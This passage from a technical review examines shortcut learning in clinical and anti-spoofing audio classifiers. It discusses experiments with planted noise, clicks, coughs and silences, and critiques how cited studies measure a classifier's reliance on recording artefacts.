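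| 20 dB controls, 40 dB patients | wav2vec 2.0 | 95.5 ± 2.8% | 53.6 ± 5.9% |

The figures after the ± are standard deviations across the three pairs of noises. They don't measure how much the scores would vary with a different set of 100 speakers. That sampling error is about five points for a score near 50%, so three of the six scores without noise (54.1, 51.3 and 53.6%) can't be distinguished from guessing.

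Amiri and Kodrasi take a better score with noise than without it as confirmation that the network has learned the noise. For the 20 dB and unequal settings there is also a stronger argument, which doesn't depend on how the network performs on clean audio. The best score on clean speech anywhere in the study was 77.2% for the CNN and 82.4% for wav2vec 2.0, the latter after training that evened out the noise between the groups. These are rough estimates of how accurate the two classifiers can be using only the speech in PC-GITA. A classifier trained and tested on clean speech would have given a better estimate, but the study doesn't include one. Kitchen noise can't make Parkinson's disease easier to hear, so when the same networks score between 95.5 and 99.9% on noisy recordings, the extra accuracy must come from the noise.

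The 40 dB results are less clear. For wav2vec 2.0, the two tests differ by 1.4 points, which is smaller than the variation between noise pairs and amounts to one or two speakers. Amiri and Kodrasi claim a noise effect for this classifier only in the other two settings. The CNN's difference of 7.6 points is about three times the larger of its two standard deviations, so it is probably not due to the choice of noises. But the CNN's 84.8% is not far enough above what it can get from speech to rule out explanations other than noise.

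A network could use noise with a ten-thousandth of the power of the speech if it takes the logarithm of the spectrum as its input, as a near-identical CNN does in *Test-Time Adaptation for Automatic Pathological Speech Detection in Noisy Environments* (Amiri and Kodrasi, 2024). On a logarithmic scale, doubling a very faint sound makes as large a difference as doubling a loud one, so a faint hum can still stand out wherever the voice is quiet.

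Networks can also learn to use the noise when recordings have no long pauses. Each PC-GITA speaker reads ten sentences and one short text, which takes about 55 seconds. When Amiri and Kodrasi used a VAD to extract stretches of pure noise from noisy versions of these recordings, the median stretch lasted 18.6 milliseconds. The networks in the planting experiment must therefore have picked up much of the noise while people were talking, and a silence test on the same recordings would have had very little audio to analyze.

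### When the patients have the cleaner recordings

In the unequal setting, the controls' recordings had a hundred times as much noise power, relative to the speech, as the patients'. This may explain why both classifiers fell so close to 50% on clean speech, even though wav2vec 2.0 had kept 70.3% when everyone's recordings had 20 dB. Clean recordings resemble the patients' recordings more than the controls', so a classifier that relies on noise level would call almost everyone a patient. It would be right about half the time, since half of them are patients. Such a classifier would also diagnose Parkinson's disease more often if a clinic bought a better microphone. Amiri and Kodrasi don't give separate error rates for patients and controls, which would show whether the classifiers called almost everyone a patient.

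With 20 dB of noise in every recording, the frozen wav2vec 2.0 classifier could reach 98.1% by telling two noises apart and hardly needed the voice. It still got 70.3% of the speakers right when the noise was gone, so learning the shortcut hadn't stopped it from learning something about the speech.

### Does freezing the speech model help?

Schu and colleagues suggested that a frozen wav2vec 2.0 should be less susceptible to noise, although theirs performed close to chance even on speech. Amiri and Kodrasi got 98.1% from a frozen wav2vec 2.0 with planted noise, so freezing the model evidently doesn't stop a classifier from using the noise. The pretrained representations contain enough information about the background for two small layers to detect it.

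Amiri and Kodrasi's settings also fit the idea that Schu and colleagues' training steps were too small. Amiri and Kodrasi started with steps more than 300 times as large (a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.00003), and their classifier learned from both the speech and the noise.

The frozen model still showed some resistance to noise. It did better than the CNN on clean speech after training at 20 dB, and at 40 dB the noise had no measurable effect on it. But the advantage disappeared in the unequal setting, and it may depend on the classifier used on top of the frozen network. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) tested this by mixing everyday sounds, such as coughs and pig noises, with unrelated backgrounds 8 dB quieter. The classifiers learned each sound from five examples and then had to recognise it with either the same backgrounds or backgrounds reassigned between the sounds.

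The reassignment lowered the performance of large frozen audio models by 1.5 to 18.6 percentage points. For one of these models, CLAP, the drop ranged from under 2 points to nearly 14, depending on the method used to turn its output into a label. The method with the smallest drops compares all the test recordings with one another, so it is of limited use to a doctor assessing a single patient.

### Four emotions, four noises

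Amiri and colleagues later repeated the added-noise experiment with four classes instead of two. They used IEMOCAP, a non-clinical collection of acted and improvised emotional speech, and trained a classifier on wav2vec 2.0 features to label each of 5,531 samples as angry, neutral, sad or happy. They added a different background noise to each emotion (a kitchen, a park, a meeting or a cafeteria). They tested on one recording session at a time, with speakers who didn't appear in the other four.

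Unlike the Parkinson's study, this experiment includes a score for a classifier trained and tested on clean speech. That classifier averaged 59.3% accuracy across the four emotions, where guessing would give 25%. With this score, we can split the gap between the noisy and clean tests into two parts, shown in the last two columns here.

| SNR | Same noise | No noise | Gain over 59.3% with noise | Loss from 59.3% without noise |
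|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 82.5% | 44.2% | 23.2 points | 15.1 points |
| 10 dB | 94.4% | 28.2% | 35.1 points | 31.1 points |
| Random, 10 to 20 dB | 88.6% | 38.3% | 29.3 points | 21.0 points |

The gain is good evidence that the classifier used the noise, because the experimenters created the only link between the added sounds and emotion. Training with noise sometimes makes a network generalise a little better, but that wouldn't explain a gain of 23 or 35 points.

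The loss is harder to interpret. The classifier may have learned less about the speech because the noise made the task easy, or it may have learned about speech in noise and failed to apply what it learned to speech without noise. Either could explain why it scored barely above guessing at 10 dB. Amiri and colleagues report no spread for any of these scores, but the differences at every level are too large for that to matter much.

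### Clean recordings are unfamiliar too

Amiri and colleagues use the whole gap between the two tests as their main measure of reliance on noise. They argue that a model using only the speech cannot do better on noisy recordings than on clean ones. Noise does make speech harder to analyse, but these models trained only on noisy recordings. A model using only the speech might therefore do worse on clean recordings because they are unfamiliar.

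Speech classifiers often do badly on unfamiliar audio even when they haven't learned a shortcut. In *Test-Time Adaptation*, Amiri and Kodrasi trained their networks on clean PC-GITA recordings and added noise to the test recordings of both patients and controls. The networks performed poorly, particularly at low SNRs. In *Multi-class Detection of Pathological Speech with Latent Features* (2022), classifiers used wav2vec 2.0 features to tell several speech disorders apart. They averaged F1 scores of 96 to 97% on clean recordings but lost about 13 to 20 points when the researchers added reverberation to the test set. Training with reverberation recovered most of the loss.

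Both of those studies used clean training data and noisy test data. The planting experiment instead adds noise to the training data, and the best evidence on it comes from another field, the detection of synthetic voices. In *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that distinguish real human voices from synthetic ones. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector makes both kinds of mistake equally often. A rate of 0% is perfect, 50% is equivalent to guessing, and 100% means the detector is always wrong.

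In one experiment they added white noise to all the training recordings, real and synthetic, so a model couldn't use the noise to tell the two classes apart. An older statistical detector, a Gaussian mixture model, still did far worse without noise, with an error rate of 43.5% on clean test recordings and 23.6% on noisy ones. So Amiri and colleagues' argument doesn't hold for every model. It may hold for some, because AASIST, a modern neural network, did about equally well on both tests (4.1% error with noise and 3.5% without).

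Researchers therefore need to check whether a clean test is fair for the model they are studying. The Parkinson's study includes a similar check. When Amiri and Kodrasi mixed both noises into both groups' training recordings at 20 dB, the CNN scored 70.5% on recordings with noise and 68.3% on recordings without it. Removing the noise lowered this network's score by about two points when the noise was not linked to the diagnosis, compared with nearly 46 when it was. A general sensitivity to changes in noise therefore can't explain much of the larger drop.

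### Swapping the noises

A more direct check keeps both noises in the test recordings but swaps them between the groups. Suppose a team trains four classifiers on recordings of patients with kitchen noise and controls with living-room noise. It then tests each classifier on 50 new patients and 50 new controls under four conditions. The invented numbers below show how many of the 100 people each classifier classifies correctly.

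| What the classifier uses | Same noises as in training | No noise | Noises swapped | A new noise for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the noise | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Only the speech, in any conditions | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Only the speech, but fails on unfamiliar audio | 80 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| The noise for some people, the speech for others | 80 | 60 | 40 | 60 |

The fourth classifier follows the noise for 40 people and the speech for the other 60, of whom it gets 40 right. With the original noises it is right about all of the first 40 as well, for a total of 80. Without noise it has to guess for those 40 and gets half of them, so the total is 60. When the team swaps the noises, it gets all 40 wrong. (A real classifier would weigh both cues for everyone, but the pattern would be similar.)

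The third and fourth classifiers score the same with the original noises and with no noise, so the two tests used in both planting studies can't distinguish them. Adding a new noise to everyone's recordings doesn't distinguish them either. That test helps show whether a classifier would work in another clinic, but it doesn't explain a low score. Only the swapped test distinguishes the two classifiers, because the pairing of noise and diagnosis is the only thing in it that is unfamiliar.

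A score well below 50% on the swapped recordings is strong evidence that the classifier relies on the noise. If the noise only made the speech harder to classify, the classifier would drift towards guessing, and its score would approach 50%. To be wrong most of the time, it must use information that predicts the label but draw the opposite conclusion from it, and in the swapped recordings that information comes from the noise.

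Scores above 50% need more careful interpretation. Kitchen noise might mask some sign of Parkinson's disease that living-room noise leaves audible. If so, swapping the noises would slightly change the difficulty of the task, even for a classifier that used only speech. The team can check this by training a second set of classifiers with each noise assigned to the opposite group.

Researchers could also add the kitchen noise to everyone's recordings. The third classifier would still classify 80 people correctly, since it trained with that noise. The fourth would classify 60 correctly, and most of its mistakes would be labelling controls as patients.

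### The swapped test on synthetic voices

Neither planting study includes a swapped test, but researchers have run one on detectors of synthetic speech. In *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) added white noise at a random SNR between 0 and 30 dB to only one class of recordings. When the noise was on the same class in training and testing, their Gaussian mixture model had an error rate of at most 0.01%, compared with 7.92% on the original recordings. When they moved the noise to the other class for the test, the error rate rose to at least 99.98%.

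The paper lists identical error rates for its two neural networks in all 21 conditions, which looks like a copying mistake, so the later results for AASIST are a safer guide to how neural networks behave. Sahidullah and colleagues found error rates of 0.01 to 0.22% when the test noise was on the same class as in training, and 99.8 to 99.95% when it was on the other class. When noise appeared in both classes at test time but in neither during training, AASIST had an error rate of 14.7%, so unfamiliar noise harmed this detector but didn't come close to reversing its answers.

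Other alterations gave milder results. With MP3 compression, AASIST's error rate rose from below 1% to about 36% after the swap, so it was relying partly on the compression and partly on the voice. Normalising the loudness of one class had a smaller effect, with swapped error rates of 8 to 10%. With μ-law coding, a form of compression from digital telephony, the swap made almost no difference to AASIST (about 2% either way), but on the same recordings the Gaussian mixture model relied so heavily on the coding that its error rate rose from 0.4% to around 80%. AASIST may have been less affected partly because its training included RawBoost, an augmentation that distorts the training audio to make networks more robust.

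In *SpurAudio*, results on clean audio fell between those with matched backgrounds and those with reassigned backgrounds. If that holds for clinical speech, researchers who test only with and without noise will tend to underestimate how much accuracy a classifier can lose when recording conditions change.

### From planted noise to real corpora

The networks in the Parkinson's study relied on noise that the experimenters had added. This shows that a CNN or a frozen wav2vec 2.0 with a small classifier on top will learn a difference in background noise if there is one, even when the noise is so low that most listeners would call the recordings clean. It is evidence that classifiers trained on real corpora could also rely on noise, but it doesn't show what a network trained on TORGO or Pitt has learned.

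In the experiment, the added noise is perfectly linked to the group. Every patient gets one noise at a fixed SNR, every control gets a different noise at a fixed SNR, and the test recordings use noise from the same kitchen as the training recordings. The link is less consistent in real corpora. In UA-Speech, for example, the estimated SNR varies so widely within each group that noise level is a much less dependable cue. However, real recordings can also differ in the room's echo and the microphone's frequency response, and a classifier can combine such cues. People also raise their voices in a noisy room, but they can't respond to noise added after the recording.

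A network trained on a large or varied dataset may still use these cues. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), which also tries to separate shortcuts from ordinary trouble with unfamiliar audio, found that synthetic-voice detectors trained on several combined datasets still relied on the non-speech parts of recordings.

The research on synthetic voices also shows that a detector that readily learns to rely on planted noise may rely on noise much less when trained on unaltered recordings. AASIST relied almost completely on white noise when it was planted in the training data. Sahidullah and colleagues then used regression to examine the scores of a version trained on the original recordings. The scores were only weakly related to the estimated SNR, and much more strongly related to the proportion of each recording that contained no speech.

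## Clicks, coughs and other brief sounds

In the planting experiments, the kitchen or living-room noise ran throughout each recording. A click, a cough or a slammed door lasts a fraction of a second, so an experimenter can cut it out or move it and leave nearly all of the speech unchanged. This is impossible with a hum that continues through every word.

A brief sound also hardly changes the average SNR. For example, a 20-millisecond click as powerful as the speech fills 1/3,000 of a one-minute recording. If the SNR was 20 dB without the click, the click raises the average noise power from 0.0100 to about 0.0103 of the speech power, and the SNR falls to 19.9 dB. If every patient's recording had such a click and no control's did, comparing average SNRs would not reveal the difference.

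Clinical recordings contain many brief sounds. *Dementia classification from spontaneous speech using wrapper-based feature selection* (2025) lists buzzers, ringing phones and sudden environmental noises in the Pitt recordings. *Identification of Cognitive Decline from Spoken Language through Feature Selection* (2024) reports buzzers, typing and emergency vehicles in ADReSS. That study's noise filter added short bursts of noise at the start of the recordings, and the researchers cut these bursts out by hand.

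Starting a recording can leave a sound near the beginning, such as a switch press, a mouse click or a bump of the microphone. Jouaiti and Ma checked the MDVR-KCL files by hand and found that the readings all began with silence, set-up noises or faint speech from the experimenter. A classifier can use such sounds to predict the diagnosis only if they differ between the groups, for example because a nurse starts the patients' recorder by hand and a computer starts the controls'. Classifiers given only the first second of the MDVR-KCL files scored 0.67, 0.67 and 0.54, against about 0.50 for guessing, but the test set was too small to show whether the openings differ between the groups.

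No published study seems to have added clicks or coughs to just one group of disease recordings. Kopar and colleagues added only noise and reverberation to theirs. *Impact of Environmental Noise on Alzheimer's Disease Detection from Speech* (Novikova, 2022) studied how fifteen types of environmental noise affect detection, but not whether a classifier learns a sound that occurs in only one group. The evidence on brief sounds therefore comes from work on recognising emotions and everyday sounds and on detecting fake speech.

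### Five tests for a click

A team can test whether a classifier would learn to use the click of a recorder switch if it occurred at the start of every patient's recording. The team takes recordings that have no clicks, inserts one at the start of only the patients' recordings, and trains a classifier on the result. If this classifier does better on new recordings with clicks added the same way than one trained and tested without the clicks, it has learned to use them. This result would also show that such a short sound can affect a classifier even when the software averages its features over a whole recording.

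Next, the team removes the click from the test recordings. If accuracy drops, the classifier was relying on the click even though it also had the speech. Removing a real click means cutting out a piece of the recording, which could itself lower accuracy by clipping the first word. To estimate that effect, the team can cut the same length from recordings without a click.

The team can then put the click in the controls' recordings instead, as in the test with swapped noises. If the classifier starts labelling controls as patients, the earlier drop in accuracy was not caused only by the absence of a familiar sound. Clicks might still push any classifier of this type towards "patient", whatever its training. The team can check this by testing the same click on a classifier trained on the original recordings.

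A click inserted at the start of a recording delays everything after it, and some classifiers use only the first few seconds. Moving the click to the middle helps test whether either of these explains a change in the label. If the click changes the label wherever it occurs, neither the delay nor the classifier's short window can be the reason.

Finally, the team replaces the click with a different sound of equal energy in the same position, such as a burst of white noise. If the burst has the same effect, the classifier responds to sudden loud sounds in general, such as a dropped pen. If it has no effect, the classifier has learned something more specific about the click.

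### Coughs in happy speech

Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, ran the first of these tests with coughs. They used IEMOCAP, the collection of emotional speech from the four-noise experiment. They added one of 40 coughs from a library of environmental sounds at a random point in each utterance labelled happy, and left the angry, sad and neutral utterances unchanged. They then trained a classifier on four recording sessions and tested it on the fifth.

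The AUC for recognising happy speech was 0.761 with the original recordings and 0.943 with the coughs added. The classifier averaged its wav2vec 2.0 features over the whole utterance, but this did not stop it from using the coughs. Their positions were random, so position could not have been the cue. However, the same 40 coughs were apparently used for both training and testing, so the classifier may have learned to recognise those particular coughs rather than coughing in general.

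The team then tried to find the coughs without using its knowledge of where they were. It did this with a time-localised explanation, which estimates how much each moment of a recording matters to the classifier's output:

1. Divide the recording into segments of 100 milliseconds.
2. Make about 3,000 altered copies, each with a different 20 to 40% of the segments silenced.
3. Run every copy through the classifier and note its score for the label it gave the original recording.
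4. Train a random forest to predict that score from the list of silenced segments.
5. Rank the segments by their importance in the random forest.

For the classifier trained with coughs, this ranking picked out the segments inside the cough with an average AUC of 0.92.

Explaining a classifier's decisions over time suits brief sounds much better than steady noise. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) describes a network trained on spoken digits, with noise added only to the zeros. The network labelled 98% of noisy recordings "zero", whatever the digit. An explanation over time showed only that it was using the quiet moments before and after the digit, while an explanation by frequency located the noise below 50 Hz.

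### A highlighted sound need not be a shortcut

Bolaños and colleagues also examined the classifier trained on the original recordings, using one happy utterance with an added cough as an example. The word "great" mattered most to the prediction, followed by phrases such as "fully approve". The cough also had some influence, although nothing in the training data linked coughing with happiness. They suggest that the training data contained very few coughs, so the unfamiliar sound affected the classifier's scores.

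Two details of the method make this less surprising. The random forest's importance values have no sign, so they show that silencing a segment changes the score, but not in which direction. The cough may therefore have made the utterance seem less happy. The cough also overlapped the speech, so silencing it removed some of the speech too.

The material used to fill the gaps also affects which segments an explanation chooses. *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening* (2020) compared four kinds of filler by checking each explanation's three chosen segments against a reference. At least two of the three matched for 63 to 84% of excerpts, depending on the filler. With the best filler, all three matched for only about 34% of excerpts.

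If an explanation highlights a cough in a patient's recording, the next step is to insert that cough into controls' recordings and check whether the classifier's labels change. Even if they do, the cough may be a symptom rather than an artefact, because many people with Parkinson's disease have trouble swallowing, which can make them cough.

### Sounds that occur together

Planted coughs are artificial, so Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, used sounds that had occurred together in real recordings. They chose five target classes (applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids) and gave each a companion sound, such as laughter for applause. They trained one classifier on applause clips that all contained laughter and another on applause clips without any. Both classifiers used the same clips for the other four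 classes, and those clips contained no laughter.

Each score below is the average of the recall for the target and the recall for everything else, so guessing gives 0.5. "With" and "without" refer to the companion sound.

| Target and companion | Trained without, tested without | Trained without, tested with | Trained with, tested with | Trained with, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.899 | 0.801 | 0.943 | 0.868 |
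| Dog and clock | 0.856 | 0.821 | 0.791 | 0.797 |
| Bird and wind | 0.762 | 0.845 | 0.889 | 0.713 |
| Car and male speech | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.897 | 0.767 |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.847 | 0.579 |

For four of the pairs, the classifier trained with the companion sound did significantly worse when that sound was missing, and the team concludes that these four classifiers had learned a shortcut. The dog classifier did no worse without the clock sound, even though every dog clip in its training data contained it and no other clip did. Evidently, a classifier doesn't always rely on a companion sound, even when that sound perfectly identifies the class in the training data.

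This comparison may not isolate the effect of the companion sound, as the team says it does, because the target clips with and without the companion are different recordings, and one set may be easier. The classifiers trained without the companion can be used to check this. The one for birds scored 0.083 higher on clips with wind, although it could not have learned the shortcut. Subtracting this from the 0.176 drop leaves about 0.09, which could be chance with only 50 bird clips in each test set. For applause, the correction increases the effect from 0.075 to about 0.17. Liquid needs no correction, and its drop of 0.27 is the clearest case of a shortcut.

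The researchers mainly wanted to discover such shortcuts automatically. They kept only the most important tenth of each clip, had six audio-language models describe what was left, and used a text model to find the recurring sounds. This method identified the companion sound for three of the four shortcuts. For birds, whose companion sound was wind, it produced only "continuous sound". Some descriptions were wrong, such as "explosion" for applause and "sneezing" for a small dog's voice. Cutting up the clips also created new sounds, because music that stops abruptly can resemble a beep. So a person still has to listen to the parts that were kept before deciding what the classifier is using.

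### The clicks in ASVspoof 2017

The most thorough experiments on real clicks come from research on voice authentication systems. An impostor can try to fool these systems by playing a recording of the real user, and ASVspoof 2017 is a public dataset for training detectors of such replayed recordings. Chettri, Benetos and Sturm (2020), in *Dataset artefacts in anti-spoofing systems*, listened to the training recordings, inspected their waveforms and found a click at the start of 36% of the genuine recordings but only 2% of the replayed ones.

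They trained five detectors on the unaltered data, then edited the test recordings without retraining the detectors. First they cut the opening 100 milliseconds from genuine recordings that began with a click and that the detector had accepted. Then they copied a click from a genuine training recording to the start of replayed recordings that the detector had caught. Finally they inserted 100 milliseconds of white noise instead, with the same power as the speech. The table gives the results on the evaluation set.

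| Detector | Genuine recordings rejected after losing the click | Extra replays accepted with the click | Extra replays accepted with white noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large CNN | 23.0% | 40.9% | 38.2% |
| Small CNN | 11.8% | 41.1% | 56.2% |
| Gaussian mixture model | 11.0% | 47.7% | 5.5% |
| Support vector machine | 6.5% | 16.3% | 11.1% |
| Cosine distance | 6.6% | 15.5% | 11.9% |

The last two columns are shares of all 12,008 replayed recordings. Inserting the click had a much larger effect than removing it, probably because a genuine recording has other features that mark it as genuine. A team that only removed clicks would have underestimated how easily a click could change the detectors' classifications.

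The two CNNs accepted many replays with the white noise, so they seem to respond to almost any loud burst. The Gaussian mixture model mostly did not, which suggests that it had learned something more specific to the click. However, the noise wasn't a clean replacement for the click, because the researchers matched its power to that of the speech rather than the click and put it at random positions instead of at the start. They also report that the large CNN accepted 48.9% extra replays with the noise at the start, more than with the real click.

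A click's position affected the large CNN's predictions partly because the model repeats recordings shorter than four seconds until they reach that length, so a click at the start may occur several times. In preliminary tests, clicks at the end of recordings had no effect on any detector's predictions, although 11% of the genuine training recordings had a click there.

The dataset's creators used telephone dial tones to mark where one utterance ended and the next began. Traces of these tones remained in 46% of the replayed training recordings and in none of the genuine ones. Yet cutting the first 250 milliseconds from replays with a tone changed at most 2.2% of the predicted labels. Chettri and colleagues conclude that either the tones had no influence or replaying a recording leaves so many other traces that the tones hardly matter. They didn't try adding the tones to genuine recordings,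 which would have helped to decide between these explanations.

The researchers trained new detectors on recordings with everything before and after the speech removed, including clicks. They then trimmed all the test recordings, both genuine and replayed, and put a click at the start of each one. In this test, the retrained large CNN's equal error rate rose from 14.6 to 18.0%, while the original version's rose from 10.7 to 36.2%, a rise that also includes the effect of trimming the test recordings. Most of the large CNN's increase in errors therefore came from what it had learned from the untrimmed recordings. Clicks still disrupted the small CNN considerably after retraining, with its rate rising from 14.8 to 21.0%, compared with 13.4 to 22.6% for the original version.

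### Trimming and adding silence

A classifier can use silence as a shortcut, just as it can use a click. In *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification*, Chettri, Stoller and colleagues (2019) found that a CNN detected replays in the ASVspoof 2019 dataset better from the last four seconds of a recording than from the first four, because replayed recordings tended to end with a longer silence. When they removed these silences from the test recordings, the network's error rate rose from 6.0% to 19.8%.

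Only about half of that rise came from losing a useful cue. When the researchers trimmed both the training and the test recordings, the error rate was 12.9%. The other half came from trimming only the test recordings, because a network that has learned to associate short silences with genuine speech will tend to mistake a trimmed replay for a genuine recording.

Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, found a similar problem in the synthetic-speech part of ASVspoof 2019, where the genuine recordings have longer silences. A small network given only the length of the opening silence had an error rate of 15.1%. The error rate of a larger network given the audio rose from 7.4% to 35.3% when they trimmed the silences from only the test recordings, and was 27.3% when they trimmed the training recordings too.

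The silences in genuine and fake speech differ in content as well as length. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* that speech synthesis often leaves out breathing and small lip sounds. They successfully attacked detectors by adding silence to the beginning and end of fake recordings, and the effect depended on what the added silence contained. For fakes made by converting one person's voice into another's, which contain about as much silence as genuine speech, the content of the silence mattered more than its amount.

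Trimming the ends of a recording removes a switch click but not a cough or a ringing phone in the middle. Cutting every pause would remove more of these sounds, but in recordings of people with dementia it would also remove their hesitations, which may be a symptom of the disease.

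## Adding noise to the test recordings of a trained classifier

The planting experiments train a new classifier for each artefact, so they show what a type of model can learn. To examine a classifier already trained on ordinary recordings, researchers can keep its parameters fixed and change only its input. They copy each test recording, add noise or echo to the copy, run both versions through the classifier and compare the two labels.

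Kopar and colleagues summarise the comparison with the flip rate, which is the share of recordings whose predicted label changes:

flip rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[label with noise ≠ label without noise]

N is the number of recordings. The bracketed term is 1 if a recording's label changes and 0 otherwise. They also calculate separate rates for changes from healthy to disease and from disease to healthy, which add up to the total rate.

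Suppose a classifier labels five of ten people as having Alzheimer's disease and the other five as healthy. When the researchers add noise to the recordings, three of the "disease" labels change to "healthy" and one of the "healthy" labels changes to "disease". The flip rate is 4/10, or 40%, made up of 30% from disease to healthy and 10% from healthy to disease.

The formula does not use the true diagnosis. Suppose the three people whose labels change to "healthy" are two patients and the one control whom the classifier had wrongly labelled as ill, and the person whose label changes to "disease" is the patient it had missed. The classifier has then made two new mistakes and corrected two old ones, so its accuracy is still 80%, although its labels have changed for four people in ten.

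Noise can change about 50% of a classifier's labels without reversing its answers. If the classifier originally labels half the recordings healthy and half ill, half of its labels change when the noise makes it call everyone healthy or everyone ill. Half also change, on average, if it starts guessing. Only a change in well over 50% of the labels would mean that the noise had reversed its answers.

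### A crying baby and a hoarse voice

Earlier studies measured changes in performance instead of flipped predictions, because the researchers wanted to know whether classifiers would work outside a quiet room. In 2022, Novikova added fifteen everyday sounds to the ADReSSo training recordings, either as short bursts or as a continuous background. Short sneezes significantly changed 10% of 182 conventional acoustic features, while continuous rain changed 90% of them.

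Novikova then trained four kinds of classifier on the noisy recordings, so the noise was in the training data as well as the test data. A drop in performance is therefore more likely to mean that the noise masked something in the speech than in a test of a frozen classifier, where the noise would be unfamiliar. When a baby cried throughout the recordings, the F1 scores of the four classifiers using wav2vec 2.0 features fell by 8 to 13 points. When the crying came in short bursts, three of the four did slightly better than on the original recordings.

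The study is better known for its claim that some noise improves performance by up to 4.8%, a figure that comes from the best random seed. Novikova writes that the original recordings gave the best average scores, although the detailed results for the crying-baby sound include exceptions, such as a support vector machine with eGeMAPS features whose score rose from 0.65 to 0.71. The best noisy score for each sound and feature set was the highest of 24. With fifteen sounds and only 166 people, some of these best scores would beat the score on clean recordings by luck.

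Novikova also advises that users of a finished classifier needn't keep crying babies, coughs or barking dogs out of their recordings. The experiment doesn't support this advice, because a classifier trained on quiet recordings may respond quite differently to a baby's crying than one trained only on recordings with crying in them.

Paterson, Moor and Cutillo (2023), in *A Pipeline to Evaluate the Effects of Noise on Machine Learning Detection*, tested four classifiers for cancer of the larynx. They trained the classifiers on clean recordings of 53 people holding vowels, then added Gaussian noise, a steady hiss, to the 69 recordings of another 23 people, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, 10 or 20 dB. The accuracy of the best classifier, a random forest, fell from 81.2% to 63.8%.

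Their precision and recall figures make it possible to work out which recordings the random forest got wrong.

| Test recordings | Cancer recordings labelled "cancer" | Healthy recordings labelled "cancer" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34 of 39 | 8 of 30 |
| With added noise | 36 of 39 | 22 of 30 |

The noise hardly affected the classifier's answers for people with cancer, but it caused the classifier to label most of the healthy people as ill. The other three classifiers also found more of the cancers and raised more false alarms when the recordings were noisy.

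A likely reason is that the classifiers used 22 measurements of pitch and voice quality, including how much the voice varies from one vibration to the next and how much of its sound is regular. Cancer of the larynx makes people hoarse, and a hoarse voice is irregular. Hiss adds irregular sound to any recording, so a healthy voice recorded with hiss can have measurements similar to those of a hoarse one. A classifier that had correctly learned to associate hoarseness with cancer would then label the healthy voice as cancer.

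Part of the effect may come from a labelling rule rather than from the classifiers. Some voices are so hoarse that the software cannot extract any features, and Paterson and colleagues automatically label those recordings "cancer". If the added noise also prevented the software from extracting features, the rule would have labelled healthy people's recordings "cancer" too.

Either way, added noise can change a classifier's labels mostly in one direction even if the patients' and controls' original recordings were equally noisy. This matters for the most detailed study of this kind because it treats the direction of the changes as important evidence.

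### Noise and echo in the ADReSSo recordings

In October 2026, Kopar and colleagues asked whether a classifier for Alzheimer's disease still responds to recording conditions when speech is also available. They used the official ADReSSo split of 166 training and 71 test speakers, and the large versions of three self-supervised models (wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM), which process sound in a series of layers. They averaged each layer's output over time and trained a logistic regression on it, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of its inputs.

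HuBERT did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.87 at layer 12. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of patients and the share of controls that a classifier labels correctly. The team chose the model and the layer by comparing these same scores, so 0.87 is probably a little too high.

They trained separate classifiers on the participant's speech, on the non-speech parts and on the full recording. They then altered the recordings in four ways, each at four strengths:

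- **Synthetic noise:** Gaussian noise at an SNR of 20, 10, 5 or 0 dB.
- **Real noise:** recorded environmental sounds at four levels of loudness.
- **Synthetic reverberation:** echo from simulated rooms, where a sound takes 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 seconds to fade by 60 dB.
- **Real reverberation:** echo measured in actual rooms.

The researchers always altered the full recording first and then cut it at the time points they had found in the original. Otherwise the noise could have changed which parts the software counted as speech, and the two versions would no longer have contained the same material. They also tested each training speaker's original and altered recordings on a classifier that had not been trained on that speaker.

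The effects of synthetic noise and synthetic reverberation differed most in the full recordings at layer 1, where noise changed 51% of the labels (about 85 of the 166 people) and reverberation changed 8% (about 13 people).

The 51% is less informative than it sounds. It comes from a classifier nobody would choose, because it doesn't use layer 12, where the diagnosis is easiest to predict. It is also about the rate to expect if the noise had made the new labels unrelated to the old ones, for example by making the classifier give everyone the same answer. The rate could therefore come from a classifier that had learned to use noise as a cue or from one that had stopped working.

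The comparison with reverberation depends on how much noise and reverberation the team added. Noise at 0 dB is extreme for a clinical interview, while the reverberation times are those of ordinary rooms, from a furnished living room to a fairly bare classroom. There is no common scale for comparing 0 dB noise with 0.9 seconds of reverberation, so the two flip rates don't show that the classifier is generally more sensitive to noise.

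Stronger alterations mostly changed more labels. The exception was noise in the non-speech parts, where noise at 20 dB changed about as many labels as the louder noise at 0 dB. Noise that is quiet compared with a voice can still be much louder than the faint background in a pause. Once it drowns out that background, making it louder removes little that the classifier could still use.

The effects on the 71 test speakers closely matched those on the training speakers, with agreement scores from 0.90 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement. The other two speech models also changed their answers when the recordings changed. The flips are therefore not specific to HuBERT or to a few unusual speakers. However, all the recordings come from the same corpus and went through the same cleaning.

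### Making the change inside the network

Noise alters everything the network computes, from the first layer on. To check whether they could get a similar effect by changing only its internal representations, Kopar and colleagues added a shift at one layer while leaving the sound alone:

1. Run the original and altered versions of each training recording through the network, and subtract one representation from the other at the chosen layer.
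2. Average these differences to get a single direction, and take the median distance that the recordings moved along it.
3. Move the representation of a new, unaltered recording by that distance in that direction.
4. Let the remaining layers process the result, and apply the frozen layer-12 classifier.

The largest effect, a change in 42% of the labels, came from layer 9 with the strongest noise and the full recordings. When the team moved the representations the opposite way, the classifier's scores also moved the opposite way, with a correlation of −0.98 between the two sets of changes. They take this as evidence that the effect is strongly reversible.

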